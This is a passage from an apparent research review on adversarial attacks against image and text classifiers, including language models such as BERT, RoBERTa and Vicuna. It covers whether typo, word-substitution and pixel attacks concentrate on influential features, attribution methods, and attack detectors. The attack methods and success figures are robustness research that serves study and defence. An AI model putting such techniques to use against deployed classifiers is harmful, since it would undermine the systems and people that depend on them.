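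The nearest evidence comes from Charmer's tests on models with defences against typos. Abad Rocamora and colleagues first imposed five restrictions on the attack, including a ban on editing a word twice, and then lifted them one at a time. In eight comparisons, lifting the ban on editing a word twice changed the success rate by −0.5 to +6.9 percentage points. Allowing characters other than lowercase letters raised it by up to 97 points. These defences can often undo a single typo, so editing a word twice should help more than usual against them. The small effect suggests that an attack seldom needs to put more than one edit in the same word, but it doesn't show how often Charmer does so.

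In a long edited news story from the same paper, most of the changed words have one edit, such as "SeZond" for "Second", but "Human" became "YuQan" and "SPACE.com" became "SPDACE.0om", with two edits each.

### Evidence from newer language models

Recent studies mostly measure how much damage character changes do, without looking for the fewest edits that succeed or comparing edits in influential and unimportant places. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), for example, varies the share of words with typos and the number of invisible characters inserted between visible ones. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), three models generally lost a larger share of correct answers when character changes increased the number of tokens more, with rank correlations of 0.93–0.96. This fits the tokenization account, but many of the changes covered much of the text, so the result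 does not show where a few edits should go.

Larger models seem to cope better with typos. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) found that adding parameters reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) found that models that write computer code were moderately resilient to character changes and most vulnerable to word changes, though the models it tested were small and older, with 1 or 2 billion parameters.

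The largest models in Charmer's tests were Llama 2 and Vicuna, which are the same size. Both date from 2023 and are very weak by current standards. On Vicuna, Charmer's fast version succeeded on 89–98% of texts, with an average of 1.6–2.5 edits. It is an open question whether one or two well-placed edits would still be enough against the strongest models of 2026.

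## Does the answer depend on how and when influence is measured?

The answer depends on both how and when influence is measured. A perturbation can align well with the influential features under one attribution method and poorly under another, and a feature that barely affected the original prediction can matter a lot after an attack changes that feature. Overlap scores, such as the top-tenth share or the share of the change inside a heat map's highlighted regions, compare a perturbation with an attribution, so a flaw in the attribution distorts the score even if the perturbation was measured perfectly.

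### Do large gradients mark the pixels a model relies on?

Many image studies measure influence with input gradients or with heat maps built partly from them. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients carry the information that a classifier needs. Their test, DiffROAR, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and rank the pixels of each image by the size of their gradients.
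2. Make two copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top k% of each image's pixels, the other keeps only the bottom k%, and all other pixels become zero.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on each copy.
4. Subtract the accuracy on the bottom-pixel copy from the accuracy on the top-pixel copy.

Retraining is necessary because a classifier trained on whole images may fail on mostly blank ones, whichever pixels remain. A positive result means that pixels with large gradients are more informative. A random ranking gives zero on average.

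For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever the copies kept less than 40% of the pixels. The pixels with the smallest gradients were therefore more useful for classification than those with the largest. For adversarially trained ResNets, the result was positive, and it grew with the attack budget used in training. The gradients of simpler networks passed the test on photographs of house numbers but mostly did no better than a random ranking on images of clothing.

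DiffROAR measures what a new classifier can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original classifier used. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each image predicted the label. Each image stacks two blocks in random order, a handwritten 0 or 1 and a square pattern unrelated to the label. The classifiers reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so they relied on the digit. Yet the ordinary classifiers' gradients highlighted both blocks. Only the adversarially trained classifiers' gradients highlighted the digit alone.

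Shah and colleagues attribute this to "feature leakage", in which the gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. When they always put the digit at the top, the ordinary classifiers' gradients highlighted only the digit. They also prove that leakage can occur in an idealised network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. The input has d blocks, and the label depends on a signal in one of the first d/2. A classifier with the widest possible margin can have a gradient of the same size in all of the first d/2 blocks, whichever one holds the signal, and a gradient of zero in the rest.

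With ten blocks, this would make an overlap score misleading. An attack that changes only the signal block should have a top-tenth share of 100%, but the gradient ties that block with four others, so breaking the tie at random gives an average share of 20%. The tie is reasonable because an attack could also add a false signal to one of those four blocks. The gradient measures where a small change would affect the model's score, not where the evidence for that score was.

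When gradients are used to rank features, a low share of the perturbation on the top tenth is therefore hard to interpret for an ordinary model. The shares of about 11% that Shirian and Vadaei found are easier to interpret because all ten of their models were adversarially trained.

### How stable is a ranking of pixels?

An attribution can also change a great deal when the image barely does. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, designed attacks that change the attribution but keep the predicted label. One lowers the scores of the pixels that originally scored highest, another moves the centre of the heat map as far as possible, and a third raises the scores in a chosen region. In one example, the model correctly labelled a photograph "trailer truck" before and after the attack, but the heat map's focus moved to a cloud above the truck.

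They tested input gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes contribution scores backwards through the network, on 512 ImageNet photographs. Even after random noise of eight brightness steps per pixel, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. The deliberate attacks disrupted the rankings far more, although integrated gradients was the most resistant method.

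This limits how high a pixel-by-pixel overlap score can go. Suppose an attack changes exactly the 1,000 most influential pixels of a photograph, or about 2% of them at the usual input size. The changed pixels overlap 100% with that photograph's own attribution, but their overlap with the attribution of a slightly noisy copy would typically be below 30%. That is still far above the 2% expected by chance, so the comparison can detect alignment but may badly underestimate it.

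Studies that score squares or highlighted regions should be more reliable than studies that compare single pixels, at least when the perturbation was not designed to move the heat map. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise mainly affected small areas of the heat maps and left their overall shape largely intact.

The instability comes from curvature. A small perturbation δ changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the score's matrix of second derivatives. For a linear score, H is zero. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient correctly describes the model's sensitivity at both the original and perturbed images, so the sensitivity itself has changed.

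### Why masking tests differ between text classifiers

Text studies often measure influence by deleting or masking words, but similar classifiers can react to masking very differently. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*, ranked the tokens of each text by integrated gradients, then masked them in that order until the label changed. BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally accurate at labelling Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. But masking never changed RoBERTa's label on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. On film reviews, the figure was about 35% for both models.

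This is partly because about 91% of the Wikipedia comments are inoffensive, and removing words from an inoffensive comment will rarely make it toxic. Heavily masked texts are also unlike anything in the training data, so there is little reason to expect two models to treat them alike.

Even within one text, the response can be erratic. A classifier was 99.1% confident that the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" was positive. Masking the three highest-ranked words one after another changed its confidence as follows:

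| Words masked so far | Confidence that the phrase is positive |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| beautiful | 97.6% |
| beautiful, images | 96.4% |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7% |
| All except "words" | 94.8% |

"Beautiful" had the highest attribution, but masking it lowered the confidence by only 1.5 points. Masking "solemn" lowered it by almost 25 points, perhaps because the other positive words were already missing. Masking more words after that raised the confidence again.

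This makes it hard to compare overlap scores between models. If masking words hardly changes a classifier's output, all its leave-one-out scores are close to zero, and tiny differences determine which words rank highest. An attack's edits could then seem unrelated to influence in RoBERTa but closely related to it in BERT, even if both models relied on the same words. Crothers and colleagues conclude that masking tests can compare explanations of one model but not the interpretability of different models. The same caution should apply to overlap scores based on masking.

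### Defining influence by how easily an attack succeeds

Masking results also depend on what replaces the missing feature. If the replacement is black, removing a dark pixel changes almost nothing, so a leave-one-out map may miss a dark-coloured dog. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, avoid replacements by asking how easily an attack can succeed when it may change only a given set of features S:

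Robustness-S = the smallest ‖δ‖ₚ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δᵢ = 0 for every feature i outside S.

Here f(x) is the model's predicted label, not its score. Influential features should have a low Robustness-S, because a small change to them flips the label. The remaining features should have a high Robustness-S, because changing only them has little effect.

For the linear score with weights (4, 2, 1, 1) and a margin of 2, Robustness-S under the l2 norm is 2 divided by the l2 norm of the weights in S.

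| Set S | Robustness-S | Robustness of the other features |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| {1, 2} | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| {4} | 2.00 | 0.44 |

Robustness-S is also the smallest perturbation size at which S is a contrastive set, meaning that changing only the features in S can flip the label. Computing it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so Hsieh and colleagues run a standard gradient attack restricted to S, which gives an upper bound on Robustness-S.

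To test an attribution method, they took its highest-ranked features as S, varied the size of S, and summarised the results as the area under a curve. Each cell in the table below gives the result for the top-ranked features (lower is better), then the result for the remaining features (higher is better). SHAP estimates Shapley values, and Yahoo! Answers is a dataset of sentences on ten topics.

| Ranking | MNIST | ImageNet | Yahoo! Answers |
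|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 91.7 / 88.0 | 45.5 / 27.1 | 2.91 / 1.97 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.0 / 86.0 | 46.3 / 26.0 | 3.14 / 1.86 |
| SHAP | 101.5 / 75.5 | 60.0 / 18.3 | 3.34 / 1.81 |
| Leave-one-out | 104.4 / 74.1 | 58.5 / 22.3 | 4.04 / 1.74 |
| Random | 193.8 / 64.4 | 56.1 / 18.0 | 7.64 / 1.71 |
| Greedy-AS | 82.8 / 98.0 | 44.0 / 31.6 | 2.41 / 2.13 |

The first four rankings do not use an attack, yet they mostly pick out features that are easier to attack than random ones, which is evidence that influence and vulnerability go together. But on ImageNet, the pixels that SHAP and leave-one-out ranked highest were slightly harder to attack than random pixels. On the text task, the features that leave-one-out ranked highest were much easier to attack than random ones. A study that measured influence by leave-one-out could therefore find this link in text but not in photographs,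 while a study that used gradients could find it in both.

The text results presumably come from small shifts in the words' embeddings, so they may not carry over to attacks that have to choose real words.

Gradients did best of the existing methods in the table. Hsieh and colleagues suggest this is because gradients need no reference value. The test also suits gradients, because both concern the effect of small changes.

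Greedy-AS, the paper's own method, adds features to S in steps, choosing those that help most on average when combined with random sets of others, so it can find features that matter only together. It also identifies important black pixels in handwritten digits. For example, the empty area at the upper left of a 7 matters because white pixels there would make it look like a 9. Leave-one-out with a black reference gives those pixels a score of 0, although an attack might well change them.

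Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that Greedy-AS unsurprisingly does best on the measures it optimises. The same circularity means that Robustness-S can't prove alignment. If a perturbation is the smallest that flips the label by changing at most K features, no other set of K features can have a lower Robustness-S, because changing that set would then flip the label with an even smaller perturbation. The changed features are therefore the most influential by definition, whatever the model relied on. The regional attributions of Wang and colleagues have a similar limitation.

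A separate measure of influence avoids most of this circularity. Hsieh and colleagues replaced the top-ranked features with random values and tracked how quickly the model's score fell. A smaller area under the curve means a faster fall. On ImageNet, the area was 220 for Greedy-AS, 277 for gradients and 315 for a random ranking. So the features that were easiest to attack also tended to matter when they were replaced. The check is not fully independent, because replacing a feature is a kind of perturbation.

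Two reasonable tests of influence gave opposite results for SHAP. It had the smallest area on ImageNet, 143, which was the best result, but its top pixels were no easier to attack than random ones, which was the worst result in the table. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP benefits from pixels that are sensitive to removal but have no real meaning.

### Influence before and after an attack

Each of these methods can be applied to the original input or to the attacked one, and the results can differ completely, as in the two-feature example where x₂ had a gradient of 0 until the attack raised it.

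Attributions computed on the original input show whether an attack targets the features the model relied on. Attributions computed on the attacked input show whether the wrong label depends on the features the attack changed. Some agreement between the changed features and the influential ones is inevitable in this second case, because undoing all the changes restores the original label. The agreement is guaranteed if the original input is the reference for the attribution. Unchanged features then already have their reference values, so leave-one-out, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give them a score of 0.

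Some early methods for detecting attacked images relied on changes in attribution. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha et al., 2019) calculated integrated gradients for clean and attacked images, masked the highest-scoring pixels, and checked whether the label changed.

| Images | Pixels masked | Clean images with a new label | Attacked images with a new label |
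|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Top 20% | 19% | 53–72% |
| ImageNet | Top 0.4% | 33% | 71–97% |
| ImageNet, attacked with a visible patch | Top 0.4% | 33% | 98–99.7% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that a small number of influential features cause the wrong labels. This is convincing for the patch attacks, because most of the masked pixels were inside the patches. One of these attacks, LaVAN, places its patch away from the main object. The pixels it covered probably had little influence on the original label, but after the attack the patch contained most of the influential pixels.

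The evidence is weaker for the other attacks. Jha and colleagues do not report results for masking random pixels, and attacked images often lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any disturbance could change their label. The highest rates on ImageNet, 95% and 97%, came from DeepFool and C&W, which both search for the smallest perturbation that works. The fast gradient sign method, which moves every colour value by the same amount, had rates of 71–76%. Even if a few pixels accounted for the wrong label under this method, the perturbation was not concentrated on them.

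In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) used the spread of the attribution scores instead. On CIFAR-10, leave-one-out maps looked clearly different after a C&W attack, and the scores varied more from pixel to pixel. Their detector flags an image when the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of its scores is too large.

The spread of leave-one-out scores can widen even if the same pixels matter. The scores measure changes in confidence, and confidence changes most easily when the model is undecided. With two labels and a confidence of p, the effect of a small change in the model's raw score is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at 99% confidence and 0.25 at 50%. An attack that left the model undecided could therefore make all the leave-one-out scores about 25 times larger without changing their order. This would also explain why the spread alone failed to detect attacks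 that made the model confident in the wrong label. To catch those attacks, Yang and colleagues also measured each pixel's effect on neurons in the middle layers of the network.

### Are attacked texts more sensitive to masking?

The most detailed evidence for text comes from a detector described by Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*. It looks for signs of an attack without access to the original text:

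1. Rank the words of the text by influence.
2. Mask each of the top 20 words in turn and measure how far the text's representation moves. The representation is the average of the vectors in the model's last layer, and the distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new averages.
3. Pass the distances and influence scores to a small neural network trained to tell attacked texts from clean ones.

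Tuck and Verma compared four ways to choose the words. Three rank words by influence, using gradient size, attention rollout, which estimates how information flows between words through the model's attention layers, or Grad-SAM, which combines attention with gradients. The fourth, a control, chooses words at random. They tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a related model, on IMDB reviews, Yelp reviews and AG News stories. The attacks were TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which substitute words, and DeepWordBug, which introduces typos. The ranking uses the text that the detector receives, so for an attacked text it measures influence after the attack.

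| Words masked | Average distance, clean texts | Average distance, attacked texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.93 |
| Highest attention rollout | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.91 |
| Highest Grad-SAM | 0.014 | 0.027 | 1.84 |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.026 | 1.88 |

Masking a word moved the representation of an attacked text almost twice as far as that of a clean text, but it hardly mattered which words were masked. The extra sensitivity therefore seems to affect the whole text, not just its most influential words.

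The averages mix altered and unaltered words, so they do not directly support Tuck and Verma's statement that altered words are unusually sensitive. Random selection also often picks altered words when the text is short. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, AG News stories averaged 43 words, so 20 random words would cover almost half of a typical story, but only about 9% of a 215-word IMDB review. Separate ratios for altered and unaltered words would show whether the sensitivity extends to words that the attack did not change.

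The result also depends on how one measures stability. *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox* finds that attacked texts have lower condition numbers in a model's early layers, which means these layers respond more evenly to small changes in different directions. By this measure, attacked texts are more stable than clean ones. A random attacked text has a lower condition number than a random clean one about 72% of the time for TextFooler and 75% for DeepWordBug. For PWWS it is 59%, which could easily be due to chance. These findings are compatible with Tuck and Verma's, which concern how removing whole words affects the last layer.

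The choice of words mattered more for detection. The table shows the detector's accuracy averaged over both models and all three datasets, where guessing would give about 50%.

| Attack | Random words | Attention rollout | Grad-SAM | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 71% | 73% | 80% | 83% |
| TextFooler | 78% | 79% | 85% | 89% |
| DeepWordBug | 83% | 85% | 89% | 93% |

The 10–12 point advantage of choosing words by gradient rather than at random may not come entirely from masking better words. The detector also receives the influence scores, and in the random version every chosen word has a score of 1. The sizes of the gradients could therefore help the detector recognize an attack, whichever words it masks.

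### Do gradients find the altered words?

Tuck and Verma also used normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) to measure how well each ranking places the words the attack altered near the top. In the standard version, an altered word at position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to the total, so a word in first place adds 1, one in third adds 0.5 and one in twentieth adds about 0.23. NDCG@20 is the total for the top 20 words divided by the highest total any ranking could achieve.

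Suppose an attack altered two words. A ranking that puts them first and third scores 1.5. The best possible ranking puts them first and second and scores 1.63, so the first ranking's NDCG is 1.5/1.63, or 0.92. A ranking that puts them fifth and tenth has an NDCG of 0.41.

Gradients ranked the altered words best for all three attacks. Tuck and Verma mostly plot the scores as curves, but the longer version of their paper, *Assessing Representation Stability for Transformer Models* (2025), gives a few values. On AG News stories attacked by TextFooler, with RoBERTa as the classifier, gradients scored above 0.7 and integrated gradients about 0.64. A random ranking would score about 0.35 if the attack had altered nine of a story's 43 words, which is typical of TextFooler's attacks on BERT.

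Attention did much worse than gradients against TextFooler and BERT-Attack, but it sometimes came close against DeepWordBug. All the rankings scored lower on IMDB, where the texts are longer.

The strong alignment suggested by a score above 0.7 may arise because all three attacks choose words by their influence. It may also arise because the edit made a word more influential than it was before. The gradients of the attacked text alone can't distinguish these explanations, but ranking the words of the original text as well would show whether the same positions were already near the top.

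The answer also depends on how token scores are combined into word scores. A word's gradient score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so a typo that splits one token into three can raise the word's score just by adding terms. Attention scores are summed the same way, which may be why attention did relatively well against typos.

On Yelp reviews with one to six altered words, the 20 words with the largest gradients included over 80% of the altered ones, for every attack. The words with the most attention included fewer than 40% in the most heavily altered reviews. The share must fall somewhat as edits increase, because 20 words can include at most half of 40 altered ones. Randomly selected words also included a smaller share as the number of edits rose, which suggests that the reviews with few edits were often short. If so, 20 words would cover much of the review, and the 80% would partly reflect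 its length.

Tuck and Verma checked whether rankings that placed the altered words higher led to more accurate detection. They calculated the rank correlation between NDCG@20 and the detector's accuracy across 24 combinations of ranking, model, and dataset or attack.

| Results grouped by | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.66 |
| TextFooler | 0.52 |
| DeepWordBug | −0.10 |
| AG News | 0.90 |
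| Yelp | 0.72 |
| IMDB | 0.26 |

The paper's summary gives a correlation of 0.65 for word attacks, which is the result for BERT-Attack. The correlation was weaker for TextFooler, and the correlations for DeepWordBug and IMDB were not statistically significant.

Tuck and Verma infer that character attacks disrupt a model's representations in a different way. Another possible explanation is that the DeepWordBug correlation combines three very different datasets. IMDB had low NDCG scores but the highest detection accuracy for DeepWordBug, at 93–97% for every ranking, so combining it with the other datasets could hide a link that exists within each one. Gradients led to better detection of DeepWordBug than random words in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 2 to 15 percentage points. But on IMDB, masking 20 random words gave about 93% accuracy, so the detector apparently did not need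 to find most of the altered words.

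## Do images, words and characters show the same pattern when measured alike?

No published study appears to have applied the same measures of sparsity and alignment to images, words and characters, so it is unknown whether perturbations fall on influential features equally often in all three. The nearest comparisons suggest that text perturbations are sparse largely because a word or character cannot be changed by a small amount.

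### The problem of units

Tonni, Faustini and Dras, in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, give the example of a film review of 17 words and 98 characters, including spaces, that begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". One attack misspells "graced" as "gaced". Another replaces five words, including "graced", which becomes "complied".

The table compares these two edits of "graced" with an attack that recolours ten pixels of a 32 × 32 image. It assumes that the tokenizer keeps every original word whole and that each word's embedding has 256 numbers.

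| Unit | "gaced" for "graced" | "complied" for "graced" | Ten recoloured pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 1 of 17 (5.9%) | 1 of 17 (5.9%) | – |
| Original tokens | 1 of 17 (5.9%) | 1 of 17 (5.9%) | – |
| Characters | 1 edit per 98 (1.0%) | 6 edits per 98 (6.1%) | – |
| Embedding coordinates | 256 of 4,352 (5.9%) | 256 of 4,352 (5.9%) | – |
| Pixels | – | – | 10 of 1,024 (1.0%) |
| Colour values | – | – | 10–30 of 3,072 (0.3–1.0%) |

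Measured in characters, the typo is about as sparse as the ten recoloured pixels. Measured in words, it changes six times as large a share of the input as the pixels do. The Gini index corrects for input size but doesn't solve this problem. It makes the image attack look sparser, at 0.99 for ten equally changed pixels out of 1,024 against 0.94 for one changed word out of 17. Yet a word substitution has to change at least one word, so this one is as sparse as possible, while the image attack could have changed a single pixel instead of ten.

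Even within images, the number of changed features depends on the unit counted, such as colour values or pixels, and on the layer of the network. In one experiment in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the perturbations changed 0.21% of the input values on average but 19.45% of the values in the last hidden layer.

Raw counts also don't measure how much each edit can change. A colour value can move by one brightness step, while a substitution replaces the whole word. However, an attack that changes one word has far fewer possible edits to search than an attack that changes one pixel. With 50 synonyms per word, there are 850 ways to change one word of the review. There are about 11,000 ways to make one character edit with the 55-character alphabet from Charmer's film reviews, and about 17 billion ways to recolour one pixel of the small image.

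The perturbation budgets differ too. Tonni and colleagues point out that people often can't see the changes to an image even when comparing it with the original, whereas differences between two texts are usually obvious. An image attack can therefore stay hidden while making many tiny changes. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, so the budget for a text attack usually limits the number of edits, which forces the perturbation to be sparse.

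### The same attack on words and characters

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, avoided some of these problems by using the same method to attack a model that reads words and one that reads characters. Greedy Attack has two stages:

1. Blank out each word or character in turn, estimate how likely this is to change the label, and keep the k positions with the highest scores.
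2. At each of these positions, try every replacement on a fixed list and keep the one most likely to change the label.

Gumbel Attack trains a neural network on many texts to make both choices. It is faster because it doesn't have to test each word or character of a new text on the classifier.

| Model and texts | Features changed | Average length | Share changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based, IMDB film reviews | 2 words | 326 words | 0.6% | Accuracy fell by 75% with Greedy Attack and 25% with Gumbel Attack |
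| Character-based, AG News stories | 5 characters | 279 characters | 1.8% | Accuracy fell to chance with Greedy Attack |

The paper gives the length of the news stories as 279 words, but this is almost certainly a character count, because other studies found an average of 41–43 words per story in the same dataset.

Greedy Attack had roughly the same success rate in both results. Accuracy here means agreement with the model's original labels, so the attack changed the labels of about 75% of the reviews. With four news topics, chance-level agreement would be about 25%, which also means about 75% of the labels changed.

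At this level of success, the character attack changed three times as large a share of its features as the word attack, but the number of words affected was more similar. In the four news stories that Yang and colleagues print, the five changed characters fall in at most three words. In one story, four of the five are in the word "Iraqi", probably because blanking out any letter of an influential word has a large effect, so several of its letters rank highly. These examples may not be typical, but they suggest that the word attack's share was much smaller partly because the reviews are long.

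Yang and colleagues conclude that character-based models are particularly vulnerable. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of input type, since the two models also had different architectures, texts and labels.

The word attack was also less restricted than most. It could use any of the 500 most common words, whatever they meant, and in one review it replaced "wonderfully" with "4". The 2018 figures are therefore weak evidence of how many synonym substitutions an attack would need. In a later version of the paper, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020) limited Greedy Attack to words with similar embeddings.

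The method can't test alignment either, because it ranks features by influence before editing them.

A better test of alignment in the same paper compares two simpler attacks. Both replace words with those that best match the direction of the gradient, but one attack chooses which words to replace at random and the other chooses the words with the largest gradients. Any difference in success must therefore come from which words are replaced. Yang and colleagues rate the random version's success as low, but they show the results only as curves. They did not include a similar test on images.

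### What happens when words can change slightly

Researchers can avoid the constraint of changing text one whole word at a time by adding small numbers to the word embeddings. The result usually doesn't correspond to real text, but it shows how a perturbation spreads without that constraint.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, describe the standard method, which computes the change to word t in one step:

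change to word t = ε · gₜ / ‖g‖₂

Here gₜ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the word's embedding, g joins the gradients for all the words, and ε is the l2 budget for the whole text. The size of each word's change is proportional to the length of its gradient, as in the linear theory for an l2 budget. The formula therefore makes the perturbation diffuse but aligned.

How diffuse the perturbation is depends on how unequal the gradients are. Sato and colleagues shade the words in two example sentences by the size of the change, but they do not measure how widely the changes are spread. To produce a real text, they replace only the word with the largest change and discard the other changes, which reduces a perturbation of many words to a substitution of one. In one negative review, replacing "this" with "that" made the classifier label it positive.

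Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, wanted perturbations that changed only a few words. The standard method changed every word, so they added a rule that keeps only the largest 25% of the changes. This would still change about 59 words in an average IMDB test review, compared with about 13 for TextFooler's attacks on BERT.

They used the perturbations for adversarial training, and the extra sparsity made almost no difference to the trained model's accuracy:

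| Training | Accuracy on unaltered reviews |
|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92.69% |
| Changes to every word | 93.58% |
| Changes to 25% of the words | 93.54% |

Barham and Feizi did not report attack success rates, so this does not show that the sparse perturbations were equally good at fooling a model. They also used a larger step size for the sparse version, so the two kinds of perturbation were not matched for size.

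Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, also added a rule to concentrate the changes. They argue that a single limit for the whole text does not account for differences between words, so their method lets tokens with larger gradients change more. The method raised BERT's score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, from 78.3 to 80.9. It also reuses perturbations from earlier texts as starting points, so the gain may not come from concentration alone.

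*Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (Gao and Oates, 2019) gives stronger evidence that text perturbations don't have to be sparse. Gao and Oates trained one small vector and added it to every token of every text, so the change is spread evenly over the tokens and the top-tenth share is 10%. The table gives BERT's accuracy on film reviews (SST-2) and question-answer pairs (QNLI) when each vector's length is at most 0.2.

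| What they added to each token | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.9% | 91.8% |
| The same random vector | 93.1% | 91.5% |
| A different trained vector for each token in the vocabulary | 60.8% | 90.8% |
| The same trained vector | 58.5% | 49.9% |

The even perturbation brought accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing, while a random vector had almost no effect. The tokens also stayed close to their original meanings by one measure, keeping an average of about 84% of their five nearest neighbours on SST-2.

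The version with different vectors for different tokens could have used the same vector for all of them, so its weaker results don't show an even spread is better. Training many vectors is harder, and rare tokens have few training examples. Gao and Oates also did not test a concentrated perturbation of the same total size. Their result shows that an even spread can work in text, but a concentrated one might need less total change, as it does in images.

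The linear score with weights (4, 2, 1, 1) shows how discreteness could turn a spread-out perturbation into a sparse one. Suppose the four features are now words, each with one synonym at a distance of 1, and each weight is the drop in the score per unit of movement towards the synonym. The attack must lower the score by 2 to flip the label. If the words can move freely, the smallest l2 perturbation that does this moves them by about 0.36, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.09. None gets halfway to its synonym, so rounding each to the nearest real word restores the original text.

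An attack that has to use real words must move at least one of them the full distance. Replacing the first word lowers the score by 4, twice as much as necessary. Replacing only the second word is also enough, as is replacing both the third and the fourth. Having to replace whole words therefore makes the perturbation sparser but doesn't make it more aligned, because replacing a less influential word can also be enough.

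Barham and Feizi saw the same rounding problem in practice. With the settings that worked best for training, the perturbed embeddings usually stayed closer to the original word than to any other.

Together, these results suggest that much of the sparsity in text attacks comes from the rules about what an attack can change, but they do not show that a model's vulnerability is spread evenly over the words. None of these studies tested an embedding attack with an l1 budget, which could still concentrate its changes as l1 attacks on images do.

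### An experiment that would compare all three

The closest existing test across input types is Robustness-S, but it measures how easily an attack succeeds on features chosen in advance, not where a free attack makes its changes. A direct comparison could work as follows:

1. Use one text classifier for both the word attack and the character attack, so that the texts, labels and model are the same. Pair it with an image classifier that has the same number of labels and similar accuracy.
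2. Score the influence of every pixel, word and character in the original input with the same attribution method, such as leave-one-out, and hide the scores from the attack.
3. Give all three attacks the same search rule. Each one proposes a random edit and keeps it only if it lowers the margin.
4. Set each budget so that the attack succeeds on half of the inputs.
5. Repeat the attacks with the positions tried in order of influence, in the reverse order, and in a fixed random order.

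The last step would extend Shirian and Vadaei's comparison of true, random and inverted influence maps to text. It would test whether attacks work better when directed at influential features, while the third step would show whether unguided attacks target those features anyway.

One attribution method is enough for a fair comparison, but the result might not hold for others. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tested several methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, limiting an attack to the 5% of pixels that each method ranked highest. The paper's own method selects pixels that are sufficient to preserve the prediction, and attacks on those pixels needed at least as large a budget as attacks on pixels selected for the model's sensitivity to them. The comparison should therefore be repeated with at least one gradient-based method.

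The top-tenth share needs two corrections before one can compare it across inputs. First, an even spread is the wrong baseline if an attack can't edit every feature. Suppose only 40 words of a 100-word review have permitted substitutes, and only two of those are among the ten most influential words. Random edits would then fall on the top tenth 5% of the time, so an attack with a top-tenth share of 10% would favour influential words twice as much as chance. Second, the budget may limit how high the share can go. One formula can correct for both:

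alignment score = (observed share − share for random edits) / (highest possible share − share for random edits)

A score of 0 means the attack is no more aligned than chance, and 1 means it is as aligned as its budget allows. In Shirian and Vadaei's experiments, random changes would give a share of about 10%, and the maximum was about 30%. The standard attacks' shares of 10.6–11.3% would score 0.03–0.07, while the guided attack's average of 28.2% on CIFAR-10 would score 0.91.

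Short texts need one more adjustment because a tenth of their words may not be a whole number. In a 17-word text, for example, a tenth is 1.7 words, so an edit to the most influential word can count as 1 and an edit to the second most influential as 0.7. The expected share for random edits is then 10%.

Comparing how sparse attacks are when they are free to spread their changes requires a separate experiment, because a substitution can't be spread across many words or characters. Researchers could attack word or character embeddings with a limit on the sum of the lengths of the changes, which corresponds to an l1 budget over words or characters. They could then cap the largest change to any word or character and see how much success remains, as Shirian and colleagues did for colour values.

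Measuring images, words and characters alike would not require converting distances between embeddings into brightness steps. Lunk and colleagues note that multiplying every change by the same number does not alter the Hoyer measure. The same is true of the Gini index and the effective support.

Matching success rates would still not make the perturbations equally noticeable. Shirian and Vadaei found that their guided attack distorted images more visibly than the standard attacks with the same total budget. Tonni and colleagues asked people to rate, on a graded scale, how suspicious altered texts looked. Similar ratings for images could provide a rough common measure, although spotting a strange pixel is a different task from spotting a strange word.

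The table shows which parts of the comparison already have evidence.

| Input | Forced sparsity: are a few changes enough? | Free sparsity: do changes gather when they could spread? | Alignment: do changes fall on influential features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Yes, on most photographs for ordinary classifiers | Yes for l1 attacks on ordinary classifiers, but most of their success doesn't depend on it. Results for hardened models are mixed | Varies by attack, from almost none to clear alignment. **No evidence:** top-tenth shares for ordinary classifiers |
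| Words | Yes, often one to three words in short texts | **No evidence:** embedding perturbations can change every word, but nobody has measured how they spread under an l1 budget | Yes when the attack ranks words by influence. **No evidence:** top-tenth shares for attacks without a ranking |
| Characters | Yes, usually one or two edits in short texts | **No evidence:** no similar test on character embeddings | A few typos do more damage in influential words. **No evidence:** where an attack makes its edits without using influence scores |
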